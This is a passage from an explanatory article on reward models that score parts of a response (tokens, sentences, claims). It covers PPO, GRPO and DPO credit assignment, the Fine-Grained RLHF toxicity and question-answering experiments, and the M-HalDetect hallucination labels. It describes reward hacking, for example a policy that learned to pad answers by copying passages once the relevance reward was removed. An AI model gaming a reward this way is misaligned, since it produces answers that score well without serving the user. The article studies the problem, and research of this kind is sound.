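# Reward models that score parts of a response in language and vision-language models

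## Scoring a whole response and scoring its parts

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to text written by a language model. Developers use these scores to train the language model further, so that it becomes more likely to write text that scores well. Most reward models are *holistic*, meaning that they return a single score for a finished response. Since 2023, researchers have also built *part-level* reward models, which return separate scores for tokens, phrases, sentences or factual claims within a response. They usually do this to address hallucination, which is content that the facts, a source text or an image do not support. For example, a description of a photograph may contain five accurate sentences and one about a dog that is not there. A single low score does not show which sentence is wrong, and training on it can make the accurate sentences less likely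 too.

### Writing as a series of choices

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens $y_{<t}$ so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one. A vision-language model works the same way, with an image as part of the prompt. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the *policy*, written $\pi$. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, which makes its logarithm a sum:

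$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Any method that makes a response more or less likely does so by changing the probabilities of its tokens. Methods differ in their *credit assignment*, which is how they divide that change among the tokens.

Preference training usually starts from a model that developers have trained to imitate good example answers. They keep a frozen copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, for comparison.

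### The holistic reward model

People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Annotators therefore see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects their picks to scores. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$, the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

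Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the response that the annotator in fact chose, averaged over the data:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The reward model is normally a language model with a new last layer. In *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) describe how this layer maps the network's internal representation at the last token to one number. The network learns from pairs of responses, but developers then use it to score responses one by one.

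The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a given prompt doesn't change any predicted preference. Each comparison also provides at most one bit of information about two entire responses. If an annotator rejects a response because of one invented detail, the comparison doesn't record which detail it was.

### Training the policy on the scores

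The obvious next step, pushing the policy towards the highest score it can find, tends to go wrong. A reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from, and a policy that moves far from its starting point can find responses that score well and are bad. This is *reward hacking*. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for drifting:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

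The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty keeps responses varied. Without it, the policy might collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

To raise the expected reward, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples a response from the policy, scores it, and changes the log-probability of each token in proportion to a weight called the *advantage*. The advantage is a signed number that compares the reward obtained with the reward expected. A positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. The effect of part-level rewards depends mostly on how the algorithm computes the advantage.

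Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an additional network, the value model $V$, to predict from unfinished text how much reward is still to come. At each token the algorithm compares the outlook before and after:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward attached to token $t$, and $s_t$ is the text before it. $\delta_t$ is negative if the expected reward after the token is lower than the value model predicted before it. The advantage adds $\delta_t$ to the later values of $\delta$, weighted by increasing powers of $\lambda$: $A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$ (leaving out any discount for later rewards). At $\lambda = 0$ a token gets credit only for the change at its own position, while at $\lambda = 1$ it gets credit for all the reward from that position onward, minus what the value model had predicted. *A First-Principles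 Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that small values of $\lambda$ reduce noise but rely more on a value model that may be mistaken. PPO also clips its updates. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further doesn't improve the training objective. This lets the algorithm reuse a batch of responses for several updates without changing the model too abruptly.

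The value model has to be roughly as large as the policy, and this is expensive. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without it. For each prompt the algorithm samples a group of $G$ responses, scores them $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and takes

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

as the advantage of every token in response $i$. The other responses serve as the expectation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO runs often use far more samples per prompt than PPO for exactly this reason. If the whole group scores the same, the prompt yields no signal at all.

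PPO and GRPO are *on-policy* methods, which train on responses sampled from the current policy or from the policy a few updates ago. *Off-policy* training uses a fixed set of earlier responses.

Reward models can also be used without training the policy. In *best-of-n* sampling, the policy generates $n$ responses and the user receives the one with the highest score. The gain depends on how different the responses are, and Xiao and Zhu warn that language models often produce candidates that vary in wording but hardly at all in meaning. A part-level reward model can also be used to choose the response, but only after a rule combines its scores for each response into one number.

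### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips both the separate reward model and the sampling. Its starting point is that the penalised objective above has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by an amount that grows exponentially with the response's reward. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, so computing it is infeasible in practice, which makes the formula hard to use directly.

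Rafailov and colleagues turn it round. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt and not on the response. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the probabilities of the policy and the reference model:

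$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is how much more likely the policy makes a response than the reference model does, on a logarithmic scale.

Each training step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The step is larger when the policy ranks the rejected response higher. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the policy could degenerate.

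DPO in this form is as coarse as a holistic reward model. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the loss gives every token of the rejected response the same weight, including tokens in true sentences. *Fine-grained direct optimisation* refers to DPO variants that treat or weight the segments of a response differently. A segment is any contiguous stretch of text, from a few words to a sentence, that has its own label or score.

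### The part-level reward

PPO needs a reward $r_t$ for every token, and a holistic reward model supplies one number for the whole text. The usual solution is to put that number on the final token, at position $T$, and nothing on the others:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \;\; - \;\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

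The last term is the drift penalty, which every token pays separately. The part-level formula, from Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, keeps the penalty and replaces the single score:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\; w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

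There are $K$ types of error, such as irrelevance and factual falsehood. Each type $k$ has its own reward model $R_k$ and its own division of the response into $L_k$ segments. The model takes the prompt and the whole response, scores each segment $j$, and assigns the score to that segment's last token, $T_j^k$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_k$ sets how much an error type counts. If a clause and a sentence end on the same token, that token gets the sum of their weighted scores. With one error type, one segment and a weight of 1, the formula becomes the holistic one.

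Scoring the parts of a response requires dividing it into segments. Xiao and Zhu list several ways to do this. The response can be cut into chunks of equal length, which may split a unit of meaning, or divided at sentence boundaries, shifts of topic, or points where the reward changes sharply. They also note that people can say which of two complete answers they prefer, but that preferences between segments are hard to collect. Most part-level models learn instead from ratings or from labels such as "correct" and "incorrect".

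### Labels, scores and credit

The word "fine-grained" can refer to three choices. *Label granularity* is how finely annotators or programs mark errors. *Score granularity* is how finely the reward model scores a response. *Credit granularity* is how finely training assigns rewards or penalties to tokens.

Labels, scores and credit often differ in granularity within one system. Annotators working for Wu and colleagues marked errors as free spans of text, but two annotators rarely agreed on exactly where a span began and ended. They agreed fairly well on whether a sentence contained a false statement, so the researchers trained the factual reward model to score sentences, a coarser unit than the labels. Credit can also be finer than the labels and scores. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) starts with preferences between whole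 responses and a reward model that gives each response a single score, then divides that score among the tokens according to the reward model's attention to each one. If a developer adds up sentence scores and uses the sum as the reward in GRPO, the credit is no finer than the whole response, because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage.

### One false sentence between two true ones

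Suppose a photograph shows a man on a bench in front of a tree, and the policy writes: "A man sits on a bench. A dog lies at his feet. Behind him stands a tree." A part-level reward model gives the sentences +1, −1 and +1. A holistic model gives the whole description a single score, which would be +1 if it equaled the sum of the sentence scores.

The table lists the weight that each sentence's tokens receive under five rules for assigning credit, leaving out the drift penalty. Two of the rules need an expected reward for comparison. For these, we assume that the policy writes a true sentence four times out of five, whatever came before, so a sentence earns 0.6 on average.

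| Rule for assigning credit | Man (true) | Dog (false) | Tree (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total, on every token | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The sentence's own score plus all later ones | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| The same, minus what was to be expected at that point | −0.8 | −1.2 | +0.4 |
| Only the change in outlook that the sentence caused | +0.4 | −1.6 | +0.4 |
| Each score on its own sentence alone | +1 | −1 | +1 |

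When every token receives the total score, training reinforces the false sentence about the dog as strongly as the true ones about the man and the tree. Subtracting a baseline does not fix this, because training still pushes every token in the same direction. If the other responses in a GRPO group average 0, every token becomes more likely. If they average 1.8, as the assumption above would predict, every token becomes less likely, including those in the two true sentences.

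Holistic training can still remove the invented dog. Descriptions that include it score lower on average than similar ones with a true sentence in its place, and the difference eventually shows over many samples. But each total also reflects every other sentence, so the algorithm has to detect that difference through a lot of noise.

Separate scores help immediately, but the result depends on how credit is assigned. If each token receives the sum of all rewards that come after it, the dog gets 0, because the reward for the true sentence about the tree cancels the dog's loss. The dog is penalised only when this sum is compared with an expected value, and even then the sentence about the man takes some of the blame for a mistake that came after it. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a version of GRPO for step-by-step scores that behaves this way. It normalises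 the scores and gives each token the sum of those still to come. In this example, if the group's average and spread match the assumed values, its weights are those in the third row multiplied by 1.25.

The fourth row, which separates the sentences most cleanly, is PPO with $\lambda = 0$ and an accurate value model, treating each sentence as one step. Applying each score only to its own sentence also makes the dog sentence less likely and needs no value model, but it ignores how one sentence leads to another. A first mention of a dog makes a second sentence about its collar much more likely, yet the first mention isn't penalized for the second.

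### When the total stays the same

If the part scores of every response add up to exactly the score the holistic model would have given it, dividing up the reward moves it to earlier tokens but leaves the training objective unchanged. Ranking responses by their total score gives the same order. The expected total reward of any policy is also the same, and so is the drift penalty, so the policy that was best under the holistic reward is still best.

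Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* that, for reinforcement learning in general, redistributing a return along a sequence leaves the optimal policies unchanged, even if the redistribution is poor. The total of the part scores may also differ from the holistic score by an amount that depends only on the prompt, because this shifts the scores of all responses to that prompt equally. *RED* (2024), a method that derives token rewards from a holistic model, uses this to show that it has the same optimal policy as DPO.

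A common recipe makes the arithmetic visible. Score the first sentence, then the first two, then the first three, and give each sentence the difference it made:

$$\big(s_1 - s_0\big) + \big(s_2 - s_1\big) + \big(s_3 - s_2\big) = s_3 - s_0$$

The intermediate scores cancel, leaving the score of the full response minus the score $s_0$ of an empty one. Every response to the prompt has the same $s_0$. The general form of this is called potential-based reward shaping in reinforcement learning, and Xiao and Zhu trace it to a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues.

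A perfect value model would make redistribution unnecessary. In the example, suppose PPO receives only the final +1 but can predict the expected total exactly from any unfinished text. Its prediction starts at 1.8, rises to 2.2 after the man, falls to 0.6 after the dog and ends at 1 after the tree. The changes are +0.4, −1.6 and +0.4, the same as in the fourth row of the table. Real value models have to learn these predictions from noisy totals while the policy keeps changing, and redistribution leaves them less to learn. It can help training approach the best policy faster and more reliably, and in practice training may also stop at a better policy.

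Chan and colleagues measured the gains from dividing a reward among tokens by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write positive film reviews. The total reward was the same in each condition. Dividing it according to attention took fewer than half the steps to reach the highest reward that ordinary training attained. When the researchers forced the reviews to be longer, ordinary runs became unstable and often lost a good policy after finding it. Runs with divided rewards stayed stable, even when the score was spread evenly over all tokens, which adds no information about the text. The advantage was slight for summarising Reddit posts, where the average reward during training was 9.18 with divided rewards and 9.03 without. The researchers did little tuning, so some of the failed runs might have succeeded with better settings.

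Their method shows a limit of redistribution. Attention weights are never negative, so every token receives a reward with the same sign as the total. In the bench description, the dog would get a share of the +1, possibly a large one if the reward model gave it high attention weights. The guarantee about the best policy still holds.

New labels, by contrast, can change the ranking itself. With the scores used so far, the three-sentence description and the single sentence "A man sits on a bench" both total +1. An annotator might well prefer the longer one for its detail. If the developer decides that a falsehood should count double, the longer description drops to 0 and the short one ranks higher. This changes which policy is best, and more holistic training would not have led to that policy.

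Scoring the parts of a response is not always an improvement on scoring the whole. Adding a point for every true sentence favours long answers full of safe remarks. Using only penalties favours saying as little as possible, which reduces *coverage*, the share of the necessary content that a response includes. Xiao and Zhu defend holistic scoring on related grounds. They argue that the quality of a text often becomes clear only after reading all of it, and that a sparse judgement of the whole can be more accurate than frequent judgements of the parts.

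Most experiments with part-level rewards change both how credit is assigned and which labels the reward model is trained on. They replace a model that scores whole responses and is trained on preferences with one that scores parts and is trained on marked errors. When hallucination then falls, the cause could be the finer credit, the new information in the labels, or both. Separating these effects requires an experiment that keeps the labels fixed and changes only how the reward is divided.

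## Fine-Grained RLHF: separate rewards for relevance, facts and completeness

In their 2023 work on Fine-Grained RLHF, Wu and colleagues tested their reward formula on two tasks. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a policy on a reward model built from human judgements. In the first task, making a model's writing less toxic, the researchers kept the source of the judgements fixed and changed where in the text the reward arrived. In the second, long-form question answering, they collected new labels and changed several things at once. The toxicity experiment therefore gives cleaner evidence about credit assignment, but the question-answering experiment is closer to the problem of hallucination.

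### Rewarding each sentence for the change in toxicity

The policy, GPT-2 large, continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 snippets of web text that easily lead GPT-2 to write something offensive. Continuations could run to 48 tokens, or perhaps two or three sentences. The reward came from Perspective, a widely used classifier that returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1.

Holistic training used 1 minus the score of the whole continuation. For sentence-level training, the researchers called the classifier after every sentence and rewarded the sentence for how far it lowered the score. If $P_j$ is the toxicity of the first $j$ sentences, sentence $j$ earns

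$$r_j = P_{j-1} - P_j$$

Suppose the classifier gives 0.05 to an empty text, 0.05 after a harmless first sentence, 0.60 after an insult, and 0.55 after a bland third sentence. The rewards for the three sentences are then 0, −0.55 and +0.05. Only the insult is penalized, and the last sentence gets a small bonus because it lowers the score of the whole text.

This is the recipe of successive differences from the previous section, so the intermediate scores cancel:

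$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (P_{j-1} - P_j) = P_0 - P_n = (1 - P_n) - (1 - P_0)$$

The term $1 - P_n$ is the holistic reward, and $1 - P_0$ is the same for every continuation. In the example, the sentence rewards add up to −0.50, the holistic reward is 0.45, and the difference is the constant $1 - P_0 = 0.95$. With the same drift penalty, both rewards therefore have the same best policy. The sentence-level run received the same information about which finished texts are toxic, but spread across the sentences.

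Sentence-level training still reduced toxicity further, and much faster, than holistic training. The researchers sampled four continuations of each test prompt, took the highest toxicity score among them, and averaged these scores over all prompts. GPT-2 scored 0.192 before training, 0.130 after holistic training and 0.081 after sentence-level training. They also measured perplexity, a rough measure of fluency that is lower when the text is more predictable to a larger language model. It was 9.58 before training, 11.75 after holistic training and 9.77 after sentence-level training. GeDi and DExperts, two earlier methods that steer a model while it generates, had toxicity scores of 0.154 and 0.136, both with perplexity above 22.

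This is nearly a controlled test of credit assignment, but the two runs used different settings, chosen from a common grid. The drift penalty $\beta$ was 0.3 in the holistic run and 0.1 in the sentence-level run. The researchers chose these values to give the two runs similar perplexity, because a heavier penalty kept the text fluent but left it more toxic. Some of the gap in toxicity may therefore come from the sentence-level run's lighter penalty. But the holistic run ended up less fluent despite its heavier penalty, so lightening it would probably have made the text even less fluent.

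The runs also differed in $\lambda$, which sets how far back credit reaches: 0.99 for holistic training and 0.95 for sentence-level training. An unexpected reward at the last token keeps 67% of its weight 40 tokens earlier when $\lambda$ is 0.99, but only 13% when it is 0.95. The shorter reach probably worked better for sentence-level training because rewards arrived after every sentence, so credit had less distance to cover.

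Sentence-level training needs one classifier call per sentence instead of one per text, so comparing methods by training steps alone slightly overstates its efficiency. How much this matters depends on the reward. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a reward for maths problems that needs far more computation, because it scores a partial solution by sampling several continuations from it. After equal numbers of updates, this method was 1.5 percentage points ahead of ordinary GRPO. When both methods had generated the same number of tokens, it was 14.3 points behind, because 91% of its tokens went into continuations that the trainer scored and discarded. A classifier that reads existing text doesn't need these continuations. In the question-answering task, running three reward models instead of one lengthened training by about 1%.

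### What the annotators marked

For the second task, the researchers built a dataset called QA-Feedback from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions. For example, "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" has two answers because Arthur Meighen replaced Robert Borden that year. The policy receives a question and relevant Wikipedia passages. A good response gives every answer the passages support, plus the background a reader needs. A statement counts as a hallucination if the passages contradict it or do not mention it.

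The starting policy was T5-large (about 770 million parameters), fine-tuned on 1,000 human-written answers. The researchers sampled one answer from it for each of 2,853 further training questions and 500 development questions. To find the faults in these answers, they hired 15 workers, whom they chose by reviewing about 70 submissions to a qualification task.

Workers highlighted stretches of text that were irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent, contradicted by the passages, or impossible to verify from them. Fine-Grained RLHF groups the first three labels into one error type and the last two into another. Workers also noted whether the answer as a whole left out information, pointed to the passage sentences that contained it, and rewrote the answer to fix everything they had marked. For example, when asked about the Canadian prime minister, the starting policy wrote that Meighen held office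 from 1920 to 1926. He served from July 1920 to December 1921 and again for a few months in 1926, so the dates are a factual error in an otherwise acceptable sentence.

Of the spans that workers marked, 76% were irrelevant, repetitive or (rarely) incoherent, and 24% were factual errors. The 24% understates how much of the text was false, because workers did not check whether a clause was true if they had marked it as irrelevant. Three quarters of the answers were incomplete.

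Two workers independently marked 300 of the answers. Their exact spans rarely matched, since one person might mark only the wrong year and another the whole clause. They agreed more often on coarser questions: whether a sub-sentence had an irrelevance-type error (83%), whether a sentence had a factual error (92%), and whether an answer was missing anything (85%). These percentages include agreement by chance, which would exceed 50% for factual errors when most sentences have none.

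Fine-Grained RLHF used these coarser units for its reward models. It split each answer into sentences, and sentences into sub-sentences at commas and semicolons. A unit counts as faulty if a marked span overlaps it. These labels are more reliable, but one wrong date marks the whole sentence as faulty.

### The cost of marking spans

Wu and colleagues had the same workers mark spans and compare answers, and each task took about 6 minutes and cost about $1.65 per question. For the preference data, workers saw four answers to each question and compared all six possible pairs, with ties allowed. Comparing long answers is slow because each has different faults, and the worker has to weigh one answer's faults against another's.

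In the same six minutes, though, annotators either marked one answer in detail or made six comparisons among four answers. A developer who needed only one comparison per question would presumably pay less for the annotation.

ASQA reported that writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes, so both kinds of feedback appear quicker to collect than demonstrations. The time saved is less certain than these figures suggest, because workers in both tasks could see the human-written answer. Fine-Grained RLHF says that span marking should not need this answer in practice, and that it was supplied only for a fair comparison with models trained on those answers. Yet the instructions to workers treat background information as necessary only if the written answer includes it. Without that answer, workers would have to judge relevance for themselves, probably more slowly and with less agreement.

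### Building the three reward models

All the reward models start from Longformer-base, a network that reads long texts but does not generate any.

The relevance model receives the question and the answer, with a separator token before each sub-sentence. At each separator, it classifies the sub-sentence that follows as "has error" or "no error", which gives a reward of −1 or +1 respectively during training. It doesn't receive the passages, because relevance doesn't depend on them. The researchers left out marked spans shorter than five words, which mostly reflected overly strict annotators.

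The factual model works the same way on whole sentences, but it also receives the passages. Nobody had checked the facts in sentences that contained only an irrelevance-type error. Fine-Grained RLHF excluded these sentences from the training loss so that the model would not learn to treat unchecked sentences as true. Its predictions for irrelevant sentences are therefore extrapolations.

Completeness is a property of the whole answer, so the third model gives each answer a single score, as a holistic reward model does. It learns from pairs of answers with the Bradley-Terry loss. Instead of having people compare the answers, a program matched each sub-sentence of the worker's corrected answer to the most similar passage sentence, which produced a list of the information a complete answer should contain. It did the same for four sampled answers and ranked them by how much of this information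 they missed.

For comparison, the researchers trained a holistic preference model on the workers' overall choices. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a trivial rule. For relevance and facts, the rule always picks the more common label, and its accuracy is estimated from the mix of labels in the training data. For the two models trained on pairs, the rule picks at random.

| Reward model | Scores | Training data | Accuracy | Trivial rule |
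|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | each sub-sentence | 7,379 with an error, 8,059 without | 69.6% | 52% |
| Facts | each sentence | 1,600 with an error, 3,411 without | 77.8% | 68% |
| Completeness | whole answer | 6,821 pairs | 70.9% | 50% |
| Overall preference | whole answer | 14,981 pairs | 57.2% | 50% |

The accuracies do not prove that specific errors are easier to learn than overall quality, because the tasks are too different. Detecting an error in a sentence and choosing the better of two answers have different baselines, and 77.8% on facts is only about ten points above always answering "no error". Completeness and overall preference have the same format, but the completeness labels come from a fixed rule about overlapping text, which a network can learn, while the preference labels come from people weighing several faults at once. The gap between 70.9% for completeness and 57.2%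 for overall preference fits the researchers' explanation that overall judgements are more ambiguous and subjective, but it also fits the simpler explanation that labels made by a program are more regular.

In a sample of 20 of the factual model's mistakes, many involved sentences that heavily paraphrased the passages instead of copying them. More than 80% of the factual errors that people had marked were in direct answers to the question, and the model detected more than 80% of those, so it is better at detecting hallucinations than its overall accuracy implies. The relevance model's mistakes were mostly on background information, where people also find it hard to judge what is relevant.

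### How the rewards compete

During PPO training, the relevance and completeness rewards each had a weight of 0.3, and the factual reward had a weight of 0.5. The researchers chose these weights because all three rewards rose when they used them.

Leaving aside completeness and the drift penalty, a sentence without commas, which counts as one sub-sentence, earns 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 if it is relevant and true, 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 if it is relevant but false, and −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2 if it is true but irrelevant. Adding accurate but irrelevant sentences therefore raises the total reward slightly. Each sub-sentence earns its own relevance reward, so a false sentence with two relevant clauses separated by a comma earns 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, which is slightly more than leaving the sentence out. The true version would earn 1.1, so there is still a strong incentive to get the fact right.

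The relative weight of each reward affects how long the answers become. When the researchers changed only the relevance weight, raising it to 0.4 cut the average length from 99 to 75, and lowering it to 0.2 increased the average to 110. The setting with the longest answers also had the largest share of sentences that the factual reward model scored as correct, 86% against 76% for the setting with the shortest.

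The rate of false sentences fell partly because longer answers copied more text from the passages, and copied sentences are usually true. If sentences were equally long in all three versions, the short and medium answers would contain about the same number of false sentences each, and the long ones about 15% fewer.

Removing one reward model at a time had larger effects. The table gives the results on the development questions. The relevance and facts figures are the shares of units that the corresponding reward model accepted.

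| Rewards used in training | Relevant | Factual | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without facts | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, every extra sentence that the factual model accepts earns +0.5, and a longer answer is also more likely to be complete. Only the drift penalty counteracts this. The policy learned to copy large parts of the passages, and the average length rose from 102 to 179. This is a simple form of reward hacking: the two remaining reward models scored the text accurately, since it was mostly true and very complete, but it was a poor answer.

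Training without the factual reward lowered the share of accepted sentences to 64.0%, from 73.5% before any reinforcement learning. The relevance reward encouraged short, direct answers that did not draw on the passages, and most factual errors occur in direct answers. One test question asked what it cost to raise the Costa Concordia, a cruise ship that ran aground in 2012. Without the factual reward, the policy replied that raising the ship cost about $2 billion, but in the passage that figure was the cost of the whole disaster, including compensation to victims and scrapping the ship. With all three rewards, the policy described the accident and gave the figure as the total cost. Without the relevance reward, it gave the total cost twice.

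The tension between relevance and completeness also appears within a single training run. The relevance reward rose quickly during the first 250 steps and then declined, while the completeness reward fell at first and then recovered. The factual reward rose throughout. A holistic preference model involves the same trade-off between saying enough and saying too much, but the developer can't see or adjust the balance. With separate rewards, the developer has to choose that balance explicitly.

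### Against the preference-trained policy

The main comparison is between the policy trained on all three rewards and a policy trained with PPO on the holistic preference model. On the test questions, the factual reward model accepted 74.9% of the starting policy's sentences, 78.1% after preference training and 81.6% after fine-grained training. Most of the apparent hallucination remained, since fine-grained training reduced the share of rejected sentences only from 25.1% to 18.4%. Supervised training on all 3,853 human-written answers reached only 75.6% acceptance, although those answers cost far more to collect.

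These scores favour the fine-grained policy because the model that measures factuality also supplied the factual reward during training. The fine-grained policy could therefore score well by learning to exploit that model's mistakes, which the preference-trained policy had no opportunity to do. The two policies are nearly equal on ROUGE, which measures overlap with human-written answers and does not depend on the reward models. Fine-grained training scores 49.93 and preference training scores 49.84.

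Human evaluation is therefore the more important evidence. The researchers drew 200 test questions and had the workers mark errors in the answers using the original instructions. Answers from fine-grained training had fewer factual errors than those from the starting policy, preference training or full supervised training. Preference training also greatly reduced factual errors, but its answers were more irrelevant and repetitive than the starting policy's. In the question about Canada, both trained policies gave Meighen's terms correctly, but the preference-trained one also listed his years as party leader. On completeness, workers preferred the fine-grained answer in 19.5% of comparisons with preference training and the preference-trained answer in 9.5%, with ties in 71%.

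When asked about overall quality, workers rated the fine-grained answer better in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5% and equal in 45%. On 200 questions that is 61 wins to 49, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time if workers had no overall preference. The completeness result, 39 to 19, is much harder to attribute to chance. Wu and colleagues rightly point out that the preference-trained policy did not win even though it had trained on this kind of overall judgement, but its reward model was right only 57.2% of the time, so it was a weak baseline. The experiment supports the claim that training on marked errors reduces those errors, but gives little evidence that people like the resulting answers more.

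The comparison with preference training also doesn't show why the errors fell, because the fine-grained run used different labels, three reward models instead of one, rewards in different places and different PPO settings. A useful control would have added up the same three scores and given the sum as a reward at the last token. Wu and colleagues did not run it, so the only evidence here that placement matters by itself comes from the toxicity task, where the texts are very short.

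*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) later used the same data to train many versions of the three reward models, stopping some early so that they were less accurate. It then used each version to train T5 policies of three sizes. The best policies came from reward models of middling accuracy. For factuality, the best-performing reward model gave higher and steadier rewards than the most accurate one. If this holds up, the accuracies in the earlier table can't be used to predict which reward model will train the better policy. But the judges in this study were again reward models, and their accuracies, the same 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, are too low to settle a question about small differences in accuracy. The study also picked its top performers from many runs.

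Such reward models may also be unreliable on answers from other language models. Wu and colleagues did not use theirs to score ChatGPT's answers to their questions, because the reward models were trained on T5's mistakes and might not detect ChatGPT's. They read the answers themselves and found them mostly concise and factual, but short on the background that ambiguous questions need. The same concern applies, more mildly, to T5 itself after training has moved it away from the starting policy, because the labels describe that policy's answers.

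Researchers kept using the data and reward models to test methods for balancing several objectives. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) used them to extend DPO to multiple objectives, and *Bone Soups* (2025), which merges separately trained models, still ran PPO on the original three reward models. For work on hallucination, the labels were the more influential idea. Later in 2023, other researchers collected similar labels for image descriptions in the M-HalDetect dataset.

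## M-HalDetect: a reward model and direct optimisation trained on the same labels

A developer can use human labels of the errors in responses to train a reward model or to adjust the policy directly. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023) does both with the labels of M-HalDetect, a set of 16,000 image descriptions. Direct optimisation reduced hallucination about as much as generating 16 descriptions of each image and using the reward model to pick one. The researchers did not use the reward model for reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not show how direct optimisation compares with PPO.

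### Marking errors in image descriptions

M-HalDetect covers 4,000 photographs from COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes. The researchers took them from COCO's validation set because a model might repeat captions it had memorised from the training set. For each photograph, they gave the vision-language model InstructBLIP a randomly chosen instruction to describe the image and sampled four responses. They used the descriptions of 3,200 photographs for training and those of the other 800 for testing.

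Ten annotators divided the descriptions into segments and labelled each one. *Accurate* segments name objects that are in the image and describe them and their relationships correctly. *Inaccurate* segments mention absent objects, describe present ones wrongly, or offer an implausible interpretation. *Analysis* segments make subjective or interpretive remarks that the image can't confirm. Annotators used *unsure* only as a last resort. For example, if a photograph shows a man on a bench but no dog, the sentence "A man sits on a bench with a dog at his feet, and the mood is peaceful" contains an accurate segment about the man, an inaccurate one about the dog, and an analysis segment about the mood.

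Annotators could skip a few words in a sentence with many segments, and they sometimes skipped punctuation, connecting words and openings such as "The image features". These unmarked words count as accurate in the dataset, although nobody judged them.

Two of the researchers also independently labelled descriptions of the same ten images. They differed mainly over whether to label a remark as accurate or analysis, and whether to label it as accurate or inaccurate. As in QA-Feedback, people can also disagree about how much of a faulty phrase to mark. Whitehead, Phillips and Hendryx (2024) estimate from these results, in *Pre-Training Multimodal Hallucination Detectors with Corrupted Grounding Data*, that annotators agree on about 86% of segment labels. A reward model tested against such labels is unlikely to score much higher.

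### A classification head on InstructBLIP

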